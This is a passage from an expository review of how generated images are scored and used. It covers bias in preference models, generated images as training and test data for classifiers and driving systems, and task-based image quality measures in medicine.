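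Wang and colleagues compared training methods on GenEval and on UniGenBench, their own test of prompt adherence, in which a judge model checks specific requirements. They also calculated scores from preference models that had not been used in training:

| Training signal for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
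| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Pref-GRPO did best on every measure. Its largest gains over UnifiedReward scores were in lettering, from 34.4 to 47.1, and logical reasoning, from 32.1 to 44.1. Its images kept FLUX.1-dev's original style instead of becoming saturated or dark. It remained ahead when the researchers reversed a random 10% of the comparisons. With groups of eight, it added only about four seconds to each training step.

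In the experiment in the fourth row of the table, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, and they conclude that comparing images is the key to stability. However, the conversion accounted for only 0.7 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.8-point gain on UniGenBench, so most of the improvement in prompt adherence came from using a different model to make the comparisons. Win rates also do not fully solve the problem, because a model that confidently ranks eight nearly identical images still produces full-sized advantages.

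The HPSv2 row shows that a second preference model can give little protection against over-optimisation. Training on HPSv2 spoiled the colours and lowered the scores on both tests of prompt adherence, but PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training, both rose. A second model exposes over-optimisation only if its errors differ from those of the first, and HPSv2 and PickScore both started from CLIP and learned from similar choices. The same weakness limits what PickScore and ImageReward can show about Pref-GRPO's image quality, so the sample images and the tests of prompt adherence are better evidence.

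### Do preference models mark down detail?

Ba and colleagues argue that models built on CLIP and BLIP undervalue rich, detailed images. Their explanation starts by dividing the information in an image v into the part it shares with the prompt t and the rest:

I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v|t).

They then approximate the CLIP score as

I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v)).

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and two images both show all of it. A plain image with 5 units in total scores 4/√20, or 0.89, while a detailed image with 16 units scores 4/√64, or 0.50. The formula is only an analogy, because CLIP compares lists of features and doesn't measure information. But it predicts that CLIP will score the more detailed of two such images lower, which researchers can test.

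For the test, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, had a language model rewrite them with more detail, and generated new images from the longer versions. Each original prompt then had three images: one that a user had rejected, one that the user had chosen, and the new one. The table shows how often each model put them in the expected order.

| Model | Chosen above rejected | Detailed above chosen |
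|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Ba and colleagues' combined model | 66.4% | 100% |

CLIP's accuracy was close to chance on the detailed images, and PickScore ranked them below the older ones a quarter of the time. But the researchers had ranked the detailed images first by definition, without asking people whether they were better. They then trained their own model on the same definition, which explains its perfect result. Their model did worse than PickScore on the choices that people had made, so the reported improvement in average accuracy, from 79.0% to 88.8%, comes entirely from comparisons that include the detailed images.

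A comparison within one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, gives weaker support for the claim. Its images from the detailed prompts scored lower on ImageReward than those from the short prompts (0.914 against 0.955), but the two sets barely differed on HPS (0.276 against 0.277) and PickScore (22.01 against 22.03). A lower score might be correct for someone who wanted only what the short prompt described, such as a plain icon.

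The best evidence is a study in which ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. In 71.4% of comparisons, they preferred images from a generator trained with the combined model to those from one trained with PickScore. They preferred them to the original generator's images 67.3% of the time. Training with the combined model therefore produced images that people liked more, though the accuracy figures can't show that the model predicts their choices better.

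### Changes to the people in the image

Optimizing an image for a preference model's score can change who appears in it, as well as its saturation and detail. Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and several other scoring models in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They raised the scores by adjusting only the starting noise and left the generators unchanged. Their results show how images change as the score rises, but may not match what happens when a developer retrains a generator.

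The first experiment used prompts that included no request for sexual content or exposed skin, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". A classifier checked the images for sexual content before and after optimisation. With PickScore, the share flagged rose by 19 percentage points on average for images of women and by 7 points for images of men. The proportion of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

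In the second experiment, the prompts didn't mention race or gender. The researchers searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman in response to "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised the image to raise its score with the same prompt and classified the subject's apparent race again. Of the images that began with a non-white subject, 89.2% ended with a white subject when optimised with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Images that began with a white subject nearly always kept one. A CLIP network classified race by comparing each image with photographs of people who had stated their race, so the percentages include its errors. When the researchers lowered the scores instead, subjects kept their original categories more often, which suggests that raising the scores caused much of the shift.

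Magid and colleagues then scored sets of existing images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked white subjects highest even for prompts with words such as "dishonest", so a link between white faces and praise does not fully explain the ranking. For prompts that named occupations, the gender that makes up most of the occupation's US workforce tended to score higher. Men also scored higher in many mostly female occupations, but the reverse did not happen. A hospital that wanted pictures of its actual staff could get a misleading set by keeping only the highest-scoring images.

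*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* proposes a correction for models built on CLIP. The method estimates which directions in the feature space correspond to apparent demographic group and removes them before calculating the score. This could make the score less sensitive to those groups, but the generator still needs to follow the prompt when a user asks for a particular person.

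### Bad predictions and unsuitable preferences

A preference model can give a bad result because it predicts people's choices wrongly, or because it predicts them correctly and the choices don't match the purpose. Asking people to compare the same images reveals a wrong prediction, but a mismatch with the purpose shows up only when someone tries to use the image. Ba and colleagues criticise wrong predictions. Magid and colleagues did not collect human choices for the images they scored, so it is unclear which error their audit found. Raters may have favoured white subjects, or the models may have acquired the bias from CLIP and BLIP.

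The preference for attractive faces is a clearer case of an unsuitable preference. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, all described as AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Between the two real faces, people tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher even when asked to judge image quality, though the bias was weaker than when they were asked about taste. Preference models reproduce this bias. When the researchers edited one facial attribute at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52), but only the fourth strongest for ImageReward (0.30).

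A high preference score can mislead an illustrator who needs an ordinary or ugly character. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the images' HPSv2.1 scores. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The faces' predicted attractiveness also rose, from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the higher-scoring images no longer showed what the prompt had requested.

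Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the same conflict with other subjects. They rewrote 300 captions to request things that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or sad expressions. They generated one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, then tested whether each preference model gave the higher score to the image that fitted the rewritten caption. To determine which image fitted, they used a judge model that agreed well with human raters.

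| Model | Fitting image scored higher |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which were not trained on human preferences, did best. Their results show that networks of this kind can recognise the requested features, so the preference models' failures probably come from their later training on preferences. HPSv3 predicts ordinary preferences better than PickScore or ImageReward, but here it did worse than guessing. HPSv3 does what its developers trained it to do, so Guo and colleagues don't consider this a technical failure. They object to using one average taste to overrule a user's explicit request.

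More accurate data can correct a model's wrong predictions of what people prefer, but the image they prefer may still not suit its purpose. Mannering and colleagues reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores for one generator's images from 0.33 to 0.09 by subtracting an estimate of attractiveness's effect. They could do this because they knew attractiveness was irrelevant and could measure it. A similar correction would not work for wiring diagrams judged by people who can't read them, because a model could predict all their votes and still give a high score to a diagram that doesn't work.

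## Generated images as training and test data

Researchers can test directly whether generated images are suitable for training a classifier, instead of inferring it from a quality score. They can train one classifier on the generated images and an identical one on real photographs, then compare their accuracy on real photographs.

### The Classification Accuracy Score

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, turned this test into a measure for large generators. They count at least four earlier groups that had each thought of it independently. One of the earlier papers, *How good is my GAN?* (2018), pairs the test with its reverse. "GAN-train" is the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated images and tested on real ones, while "GAN-test" is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones. A generator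 that made one perfect picture per category would do very well on GAN-test but badly on GAN-train, because a classifier can't learn how much a category varies from a single picture.

Ravuri and Vinyals replaced every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same category. They trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the generated images and tested it on ImageNet's validation photographs. The score is the share of these photographs for which the classifier ranks the correct category first. They did this with a GAN called BigGAN-deep and two generators of other designs, HAM and VQ-VAE-2.

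| Training images | Width in pixels | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 128 | 1.61 | 68.8% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 4.22 | 40.6% |
| HAM | 128 | 46.05 | 54.1% |
| Real photographs | 256 | 2.47 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 38.05 | 54.8% |

At both sizes, the generator with the much worse FID produced the better training set. The classifier's accuracy in each category also shows where a generator fails. After training on BigGAN-deep's images, the classifier recognised none of the real photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

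A second experiment kept BigGAN-deep and changed only its truncation, a setting that limits how unusual the random inputs can be. Low values improve individual images but reduce variety. At the lowest value, the images had an Inception Score of 339, higher than the 332 of real photographs, but a classifier trained on them reached only 5.1% accuracy. FID did better than the Inception Score because it gave the lowest settings poor scores. But FID was best at a truncation of 1.0, where accuracy was 39.1%, and accuracy was highest at 1.5.

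Photographs that VQ-VAE-2 had compressed and rebuilt looked almost identical to the originals, and training on them lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Training on BigGAN-deep's images at a truncation of 1.0 lowered it by 34 points, yet those images had a better FID, 7.42 compared with 8.69 for the rebuilt photographs.

Ravuri and Vinyals warn that a high score doesn't prove that a generator has captured the real distribution. A generator that copied its training photographs would score exactly as well as the photographs themselves. One that mixed real-looking pictures with pure noise might do so too, because the classifier could learn from the pictures and the test would contain no noise. These are serious objections to the score as a measure of distribution realism, but they matter much less to someone who only wants a working classifier. Copies are still no use to someone who already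 has the photographs.

Ravuri and Vinyals then added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it. This nearly reversed the order. The only improvement came from images made at some of the lowest truncation values, which were the worst training data on their own. They raised the share of answers with the right category among the classifier's top five by about 0.2 percentage points. All other additions made the classifier worse. Ravuri and Vinyals suggest that added images should differ enough from the real photographs to teach the classifier something new, but that poor image quality can cancel the benefit. One ranking of generators therefore can't serve for both replacing photographs and supplementing them.

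### Thirteen generators from 2022 to 2025

Image generators have improved greatly since 2019. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested whether the training sets they produce have improved too, using 13 open text-to-image generators released between October 2022 and August 2025. Each generator made 100,000 images, 500 for each of 200 ImageNet categories, with only the category's name as the prompt. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on 50 real photographs per category. An identical network trained on 100,000 real photographs reached 73.0% accuracy.

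The last column shows how well each classifier did on new images from the generator that had supplied its training set.

| Generator | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
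| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest generator made the best training set and the newest the worst, while prompt-adherence scores rose over the same period. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised 97.9% of new pictures from Qwen-Image, so it had learned from them, but what it learned didn't carry over to photographs.

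The decline is not steady. Average accuracy by year of release is 45.5%, 23.8%, 25.6% and 17.3%, so much of the decline depends on the first and last generators. The Turbo and Schnell versions, which make an image in four steps instead of 50, each did worse than their slower counterparts and also lower the averages for 2023 and 2024. Still, none of the 12 later generators came within 6 points of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

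The result was similar for detectors, which find objects and draw boxes around them. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a separate network to label the objects in real and generated images, then trained a detector on each set. Average precision, which summarises how reliably a detector locates objects, was 20.2 after training on real photographs. After training on generated images, it was 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 11.0 with Stable Diffusion 3.0, 6.5 with Flux-dev, 6.1 with Lumina 2.0 and 3.1 with Qwen-Image.

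### What the newer images lack

To find out why the generated images were poor training data, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from both the real and the generated images, then repeated the training and testing. If the removed information was the cause, the gap between the results for generated images and real photographs should narrow.

To test structure, they converted every image into a depth map, which records the distance to each point and discards colour and surface detail. To test texture, they used BagNet, a network that examines patches of only 9 by 9 pixels and so can't use an object's overall shape. The gap narrowed with depth maps and was much wider with patches. The shape of a generated goldfish, for example, is evidently accurate enough to learn from, but the texture of its scales is less useful.

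Filters can split an image into low frequencies, which are gradual changes such as the shading of a wall, and high frequencies, which are fine detail such as fur. The classifiers' results with low frequencies closely followed their results with whole images, but the gap was larger with high frequencies.

Part of the loss of fine detail occurs because these generators build an image in compressed form and then decompress it. When the researchers compressed and decompressed real photographs with the compression component from Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on whole images fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but accuracy on high frequencies fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Flux's component gave almost the same figures, 70.6% and 37.7%, so compression can't explain why Flux made a much worse training set than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

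**Variety.** The third probe measured density and coverage in CLIP's feature space. Many of the generators that did badly had high density and low coverage, so their images crowded into a few regions near real photographs. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both, which suggests that their images lay far from real photographs. The sample pictures fit these figures, as the newer generators tended to put one clearly visible object in the middle of the frame, against a plain or blurred background. A classifier trained on real photographs recognises such pictures easily, but a real photograph of a backpack may show it half hidden under a table.

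### More detailed prompts

All of these accuracy figures come from prompts that named only a category. In a second condition, a language model described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, covering the background, the foreground and every visible object. The researchers then used each description as a prompt, with the category name in front.

With captions as prompts, accuracy and coverage rose and density fell, with the largest changes among generators that had done badly with category names. Qwen-Image, last in the table, was among those that did well with captions. This is probably because a generator that follows prompts closely produces similar images from the same prompt, so the variety has to come from the prompts. Given "rocking chair" 500 times, it makes its typical rocking chair each time, but it will make a row of them on a misty porch if a caption describes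 one. When the researchers cut the number of captions to 100 per category and made five images from each, the generators that depended most on captions benefited less from additional images.

Captions did little to improve texture or high frequencies. Writing them also required real photographs, and someone with 100,000 labelled photographs usually doesn't need generated ones. Adamkiewicz and colleagues call this a best case for that reason. A language model could write varied captions without photographs, but their results don't show how well that would work.

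The 9.9% figure applies to Qwen-Image with a particular kind of prompt, and doesn't mean that its images are useless for training. The study also covers only 200 categories and open generators, and most of its analysis concerns classification. Its main trend still contradicts the common assumption that a generator that makes better pictures must also make better data.

### Seven scores and two retinal tasks

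Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared training results mainly with prompt-adherence scores. Wu, Liu and colleagues compared training results with distribution scores in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026). They tested 24 versions of three generators, using images of the retina.

The first task was to sort photographs of the back of the eye by whether they showed signs of glaucoma that called for a referral. Of about 81,000 training photographs, only 2,616 did. The researchers added 75,921 generated images with glaucoma, which made the two groups equal in size, and trained two kinds of classifier. They measured the results by the F1 score for glaucoma:

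F1 = 2h / (2h + a + m),

where h is the number of cases the classifier found, a is the number of false alarms and m is the number it missed. A classifier that found 60 cases, missed 40 and raised 20 false alarms would have an F1 of 120/180, or 67%. Without generated images, the two classifiers scored 64.6% and 63.7%.

The second task was to mark three layers of the retina in cross-sectional scans. The researchers trained two networks on 200 generated scans and scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which is the same formula applied to pixels.

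The seven distribution scores included FID, KID, CMMD and a Fréchet distance that used features from RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. To compare each score with the task results, Wu and colleagues used Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of generator versions and checks whether the two measures order them the same way:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

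Low values of these scores are good and high values of F1 are good, so a perfect score would have a τ of −1.

The ten versions of StyleGAN3, a GAN, were successive stages of one training run, over which FID fell from 176 to 17. For all seven scores, τ was between +0.64 and +0.69. Ten versions make 45 pairs, and a τ of 0.69 means that in 38 of them the version with the better score led to the worse classifier. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues considered FID most dependable for this kind of comparison, tracking a single generator as it learns. FID may well have tracked how closely the images resembled real ones, but using it to pick the best stage for this task would have led to a poor choice. Because τ depends only on order, it doesn't show how much F1 differed between versions.

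For the two diffusion models, τ had the right sign but was weak, between −0.05 and −0.43, and never statistically significant. This is limited evidence against the scores, because a moderately useful score could easily have missed significance. Each diffusion model had only seven versions, which make 21 pairs, and a score had to order at least 18 of them correctly to pass the usual test.

The seven scores mostly agreed with one another, and features from a network trained on retinas did no better than features from ImageNet. We would expect both results if the problem is measuring closeness to a reference set at all. Wu and colleagues suggest reduced variety, too few difficult cases, and generated images that don't match their labels as possible causes, but they don't claim to know the mechanism. A separate classifier classified about 93% of StyleGAN3's images as glaucoma, so wrong labels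 can't be the whole explanation. If most of the images showed obvious glaucoma, they could closely resemble the real cases and still do little to help a classifier learn to judge the doubtful ones.

### Satellite images and human ratings

Çağlar and Temizel (2026), in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, compared FID, human ratings and task results. The task was to label each pixel of a satellite image as one of seven kinds of land cover. They trained six segmentation networks on each training set and averaged the F1 scores. In a separate study, 88 participants rated how realistic single images looked, from 1 to 5.

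All the sets in the table come from Türkiye, and all the test images were real. CUGAN is a GAN that generates an image to match a given land-cover map, while StyleGAN3 works without a map. For the "varied selection", the researchers chose 100,000 of StyleGAN3's 300,000 images for their diversity.

| Training set | FID | Human realism rating | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.1 | 3.54 | 76.5 |
| StyleGAN3 | 16.9 | 3.43 | 73.2 |
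| StyleGAN3, varied selection | 16.7 | 3.28 | 74.8 |
| CUGAN | 72.2 | 2.96 | 54.3 |
| Real and CUGAN | 21.3 | 3.25 | 77.6 |
| Real and StyleGAN3 | 12.1 | 3.49 | 77.7 |
| Real, StyleGAN3 and CUGAN | 13.2 | 3.31 | 77.2 |

Adding CUGAN's images to the real ones made FID ten times worse, from 2.1 to 21.3, while F1 rose from 76.5 to 77.6. The gain is small given margins of 0.4 and 0.7 on the two F1 scores, but F1 did not show the drop that the worse FID would suggest. Used alone, CUGAN's images were by far the worst training set, but as a supplement they did about as well as StyleGAN3's, which had much better FID and realism ratings.

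FID did rank the three purely generated sets in the correct order of F1, although two of them differed by only 0.2 points of FID. Human ratings reversed the order of those two. People found the full StyleGAN3 set more realistic than the varied selection, but networks trained on the selection performed better, with a third as many images.

Çağlar and Temizel base their case against human ratings on a different comparison. Networks trained on European images did better on a test set from California and Nevada (66.2) than on one from Korea (58.3), although people rated the Korean images as more realistic. But both test sets consist of real images, and the result mostly reflects how much each region differs from Europe. We would not expect a realism rating to predict that, and FID ordered the two regions correctly. The ratings for the mixed training sets are also weak evidence, because each is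 the simple average of the ratings for the set's parts. The comparison between the two StyleGAN3 sets is therefore the most useful evidence that people's sense of realism can mislead someone choosing training data, but it is a single case.

The study also shows that FID is poorly suited to satellite images. These have no right way up, so a rotated field still looks ordinary. When the researchers rotated the real test images and slightly shifted or resized them, FID rose from 2.1 to 36.5. Participants still recognised 94% of rotated scenes, compared with 97% of unaltered ones.

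### When realism improves training

Other experiments found that more realistic images did make better training data. *REAL* (Li, Jin and Ji, 2025) scored images by how correctly they showed their subject and whether they looked like photographs. For a bird species, the method starts with a list of parts and their descriptions, such as the colour of the wing. A judge model checks whether each part is visible and whether it matches its description, and the attribute score is the share of visible parts that match. The researchers also trained a CLIP network to separate photographs from illustrations, and it estimates the probability that the image is a photograph. The final score multiplies the two, so an image with six of eight visible parts correct and a 90% chance of being a photograph scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

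The experiment started with five real photographs per class and added five more images, chosen for high scores, for low scores, or at random. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting classifiers on real photographs.

| Added images | 200 species of plants and animals | 200 species of birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Low scores | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Random | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| High scores | 81.0% | 72.0% |

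Filtering by realism also improved image captioning and the detection of relationships such as "a person carrying a bed". In the first column, adding low-scoring images gave worse results than adding none.

This evidence is less direct because the candidate images included real photographs as well as generated ones, and the high-scoring sets may simply have contained more photographs. The measure also covers more than appearance. Filtering by the attribute score alone gave 77.0% accuracy on plants and animals, so about 5 of the 9 points gained over random selection came from getting the species right and 4 from photographic style. For birds, the advantage over random selection was only one point, measured with a single fixed random seed.

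The results needn't conflict with those of Adamkiewicz and colleagues. When five images are added per class, one picture of the wrong flower makes up a fifth of the new data. When 500 are added, one wrong picture hardly matters, but if the flowers are nearly identical, most of the images add little. Screening out wrong images is also different from choosing a generator whose images all look polished.

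Realism helped in a driving study too. Developers often train driving systems on images from simulators, which come with exact labels but look like computer graphics. *NeuralSRender* (2026) uses a video generator to make scenes from the CARLA simulator more realistic. Training on these images instead of the original graphics raised a detection score on real photographs from 35.1 to 40.6, and a segmentation score from 32.4 to 40.8. Images from a simpler version, which guided the generator only with the distance to each surface, were better than the simulator's for segmentation (37.4) but worse for detection (30.9).

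Adding generated images to real ones often works better than replacing real ones. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) reports experiments with a classifier that grades human embryos a few days old. Adding generated images could improve the classifier. When the researchers replaced real images instead, accuracy fell significantly once generated images made up more than 60% of the set. Below that level they found no clear loss, a more encouraging result than BigGAN-deep's, though on a much narrower subject.

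Part of the reason may be that a generator trained only on the target subject has less room to stray than a general one, which can return a studio portrait or a cartoon when asked for "goldfish". StyleGAN3, trained on satellite images of Türkiye, came within 1.7 points of real data on images of the same region. Training the generator takes a large set of real images, 80,192 in that case, so this approach makes most sense when the real images exist but their owners can't share them, or when labelling them costs too much. Someone who can obtain more real images may do better to use those. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which images from Stable Diffusion were consistently worse training data than real images retrieved from the model's own training set.

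### Generated images as test data

Developers also use generated images to test vision systems that are already trained. A company may want to know how its driving system handles a child running into the road in fog, but it can't stage thousands of such scenes. The test is useful if the system's errors on generated images match its errors on real ones.

Equal error rates on real and generated images do not show that a system fails on the same scenes in both. Suppose a system is tested on 100 real road scenes and generated copies of them, and makes ten errors on each set. The ten errors on the copies could all be on different scenes from the ten on the real images. Engineers who corrected every failure on the copies would then have corrected none of the failures on the real scenes.

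*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) measured agreement between errors for a system that describes what is inside a car. The researchers searched for rendered scenes, made with computer graphics, that the system got wrong. They then rebuilt some of them in a real vehicle, with a doll for the baby, which gave 53 pairs of images. The agreement rate is

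(features right in both images + features wrong in both) / all features compared,

and it came to 89%. The researchers conclude that rendered scenes are a reliable stand-in for early testing.

An agreement rate of 89% could mean that nearly all failures are shared, or that few are. If the system got 94% of features right in each set and its errors were unrelated, the two results would still agree about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²). The number of features wrong in both images would show how many failures are shared better than the overall rate does. The study also concerns rendered images of a cabin, and a text-to-image generator asked for a foggy road makes different mistakes from a graphics program.

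In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) measured how errors on generated images relate to errors on real ones for current generators, though not for driving. They had a vision-language model describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then used the descriptions to generate images with FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. They trained 90 classifiers of different designs on each generator's images and tested them on new generated and real images. For each generator, designs that made more errors on generated images also made more errors on real ones. The relation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where variation in one error rate accounted for 92% of the variation in the other.

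Generated test images could therefore help a developer choose between designs. They could not reliably show how often the chosen design would fail, because error rates on generated images and on photographs can rise together while one stays far above the other. They can also mislead a developer choosing between generators. In the table from Adamkiewicz and colleagues, the classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures did far better on generated test images than the one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's, but far worse on photographs.

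Odunlami and colleagues also proved that accuracy on generated images does not, in general, guarantee accuracy on real ones. If some real images lie outside anything the generator can produce, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be right about every generated image and wrong about every one of those real images, and testing on generated images will never reveal the errors. They built such a classifier by training it on generated images with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. It misclassified 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of real ones. They point out that nobody would produce such a classifier by accident. But it could exist only because the network could tell generated images from real ones. A separate network did so almost perfectly for all four generators, even though many of the generated images looked like photographs to people.

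Ratings of how natural images look can't replace a comparison of the errors a model makes on simulated and real images. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), people rated simulated road scenes at 3.89 for naturalness and real ones at 3.98. Despite the similar ratings, a lane detector could still fail on different scenes in each set. Similarity scores have the same weakness. In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), Stable Diffusion XL generated pictures of vehicles to expose failures in an object detector, and 6.58% of them did. Measures of similarity to a starting picture didn't differ significantly between the images that caused failures and the others. This suggests that the detector didn't fail only on badly made images, but it doesn't show that the detector would miss the same car in the street.

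A generated test image may also have the wrong label. If a developer asks for a pedestrian at a crossing and the generator leaves the pedestrian out, a detector that correctly finds nobody is marked wrong. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that text prompts can be unreliable for controlling diffusion models when a test depends on exact details of an object. Someone has to check that the images match their labels before counting the detector's errors.

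Even when a system answers correctly on both a real image and its simulated copy, it may do so for different reasons. A steering network might turn left at a real bend because of the lane markings, and at the simulated copy because of a row of trees. It would pass both tests, then fail on a simulated road without trees for a reason unrelated to real driving. *C-DFF* (2026) compares which parts of a scene, such as road or vegetation, most affect a system's output in each version. It uses real drives from the KITTI collection and simulated copies that, as *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) explains, follow the same camera path frame by frame. The method found shifts in what the systems relied on, which can help engineers decide what to correct in the simulator.

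Some differences between real and generated test images are harmless. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain, distinguishes whether a gap is measurable from whether it changes the test's conclusion. Suppose a detector must find 95% of pedestrians in heavy rain. If it finds 70% in simulated rain, it fails even if the simulation throws the result off by five percentage points. If it finds 96%, the same error could put an unsafe system on the road.

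## Generated and enhanced images in medicine

Medical physicists worked out how to score images by their usefulness long before generative models could produce scans. A medical image often has a purpose that is easy to state, such as finding a tumour, and researchers can usually establish the right answer. In *Objective assessment of image quality* (1990), Barrett expressed quality as a signal-to-noise ratio for a particular task. Measurement noise lowers this ratio, and so do differences between patients, because normal variation in anatomy can hide a lesion or look like one.

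### The Hotelling observer

Myers (2016), in *Image Quality*, a set of course slides, describes how a mathematical observer decides whether a lesion is present. The observer turns the image into one number and answers "lesion" if that number is above a threshold. An ideal observer would calculate the number from the full probabilities of images with and without the lesion, but for real anatomy these are usually too complicated to work out. The Hotelling observer uses a weighted sum of the pixels instead, and its performance is

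SNR² = sᵀK⁻¹s.

The best weights are K⁻¹s, where s lists how much the lesion changes each pixel and K⁻¹ is the inverse of the pixels' covariance matrix, K. These weights account for both the noise in each pixel and the noise that pixels share.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and a lesion brightens each of them by 1, so that s = (1, 1). In real scans, each pixel has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.5. The two pixels are interchangeable, so the best weighted sum is simply their total:

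1. The lesion raises the total by 2.
2. The variance of the total is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.
3. The SNR is 2/√3, or 1.15.

Suppose a generator gets each pixel's variance right but loses the correlation between pixels. The variance of the total falls to 2, and the SNR rises to 2/√2, or 1.41. If the pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution, an observer shown one image with the lesion and one without will pick the one with the lesion 79% of the time with real scans and 84% of the time with generated ones. Checking the pixels one at a time would not reveal the error, and a researcher who tested a new scanner design on the generated images would overestimate how visible the lesion is.

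The same fault can also make a lesion seem harder to find. If a lesion brightens one pixel by 1 and darkens the other by 1, the best observer subtracts one pixel from the other. In real scans the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, which gives an SNR of 2. In the generated images the SNR is still 1.41. How much the missing correlation matters therefore depends on the lesion.

Zhou, Bhadra and colleagues applied the formula to generated brain scans in *Learning stochastic object models from medical imaging measurements* (2021). They simulated scanner data from 15,000 real MRI slices, trained GANs on the results, and calculated the SNR for a faint signal of known shape at a fixed position. The SNR was 1.72 for the real slices. The table shows some of their results. The "noise-aware" GANs include a model of the scanner so they can learn what the anatomy looks like without the noise.

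| Scanner data used for training | Generator | FID | SNR (real slices: 1.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but very noisy | Ordinary GAN | 146.92 | 1.10 |
| Complete but very noisy | Noise-aware GAN | 21.24 | 1.66 |
| Four fifths of the data | Noise-aware GAN | 16.40 | 1.66 |
| Half of the data | Noise-aware GAN | 37.76 | 1.73 |
| A quarter of the data | Noise-aware GAN | 109.41 | 1.77 |
| A quarter of the data | Noise-aware GAN, older design | 118.27 | 1.84 |

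The ordinary GAN reproduced the scanner's noise as though it were part of the brain, which made the signal much too hard to detect. The older noise-aware design, trained on a quarter of the data, made the signal slightly too easy to detect, probably because the generator had learned too little of the variation that normally hides a lesion. FID was worst for the generator with the worst SNR but was otherwise a poor guide to SNR. A set with an FID of 109 and visible distortions came about as close to the true SNR as a set with an FID of 16. The smaller differences in SNR may be due to chance, because the results include no margins of error. The results also cover only one signal in one place, and the images with visible distortions could be useless for judging the distorted structures.

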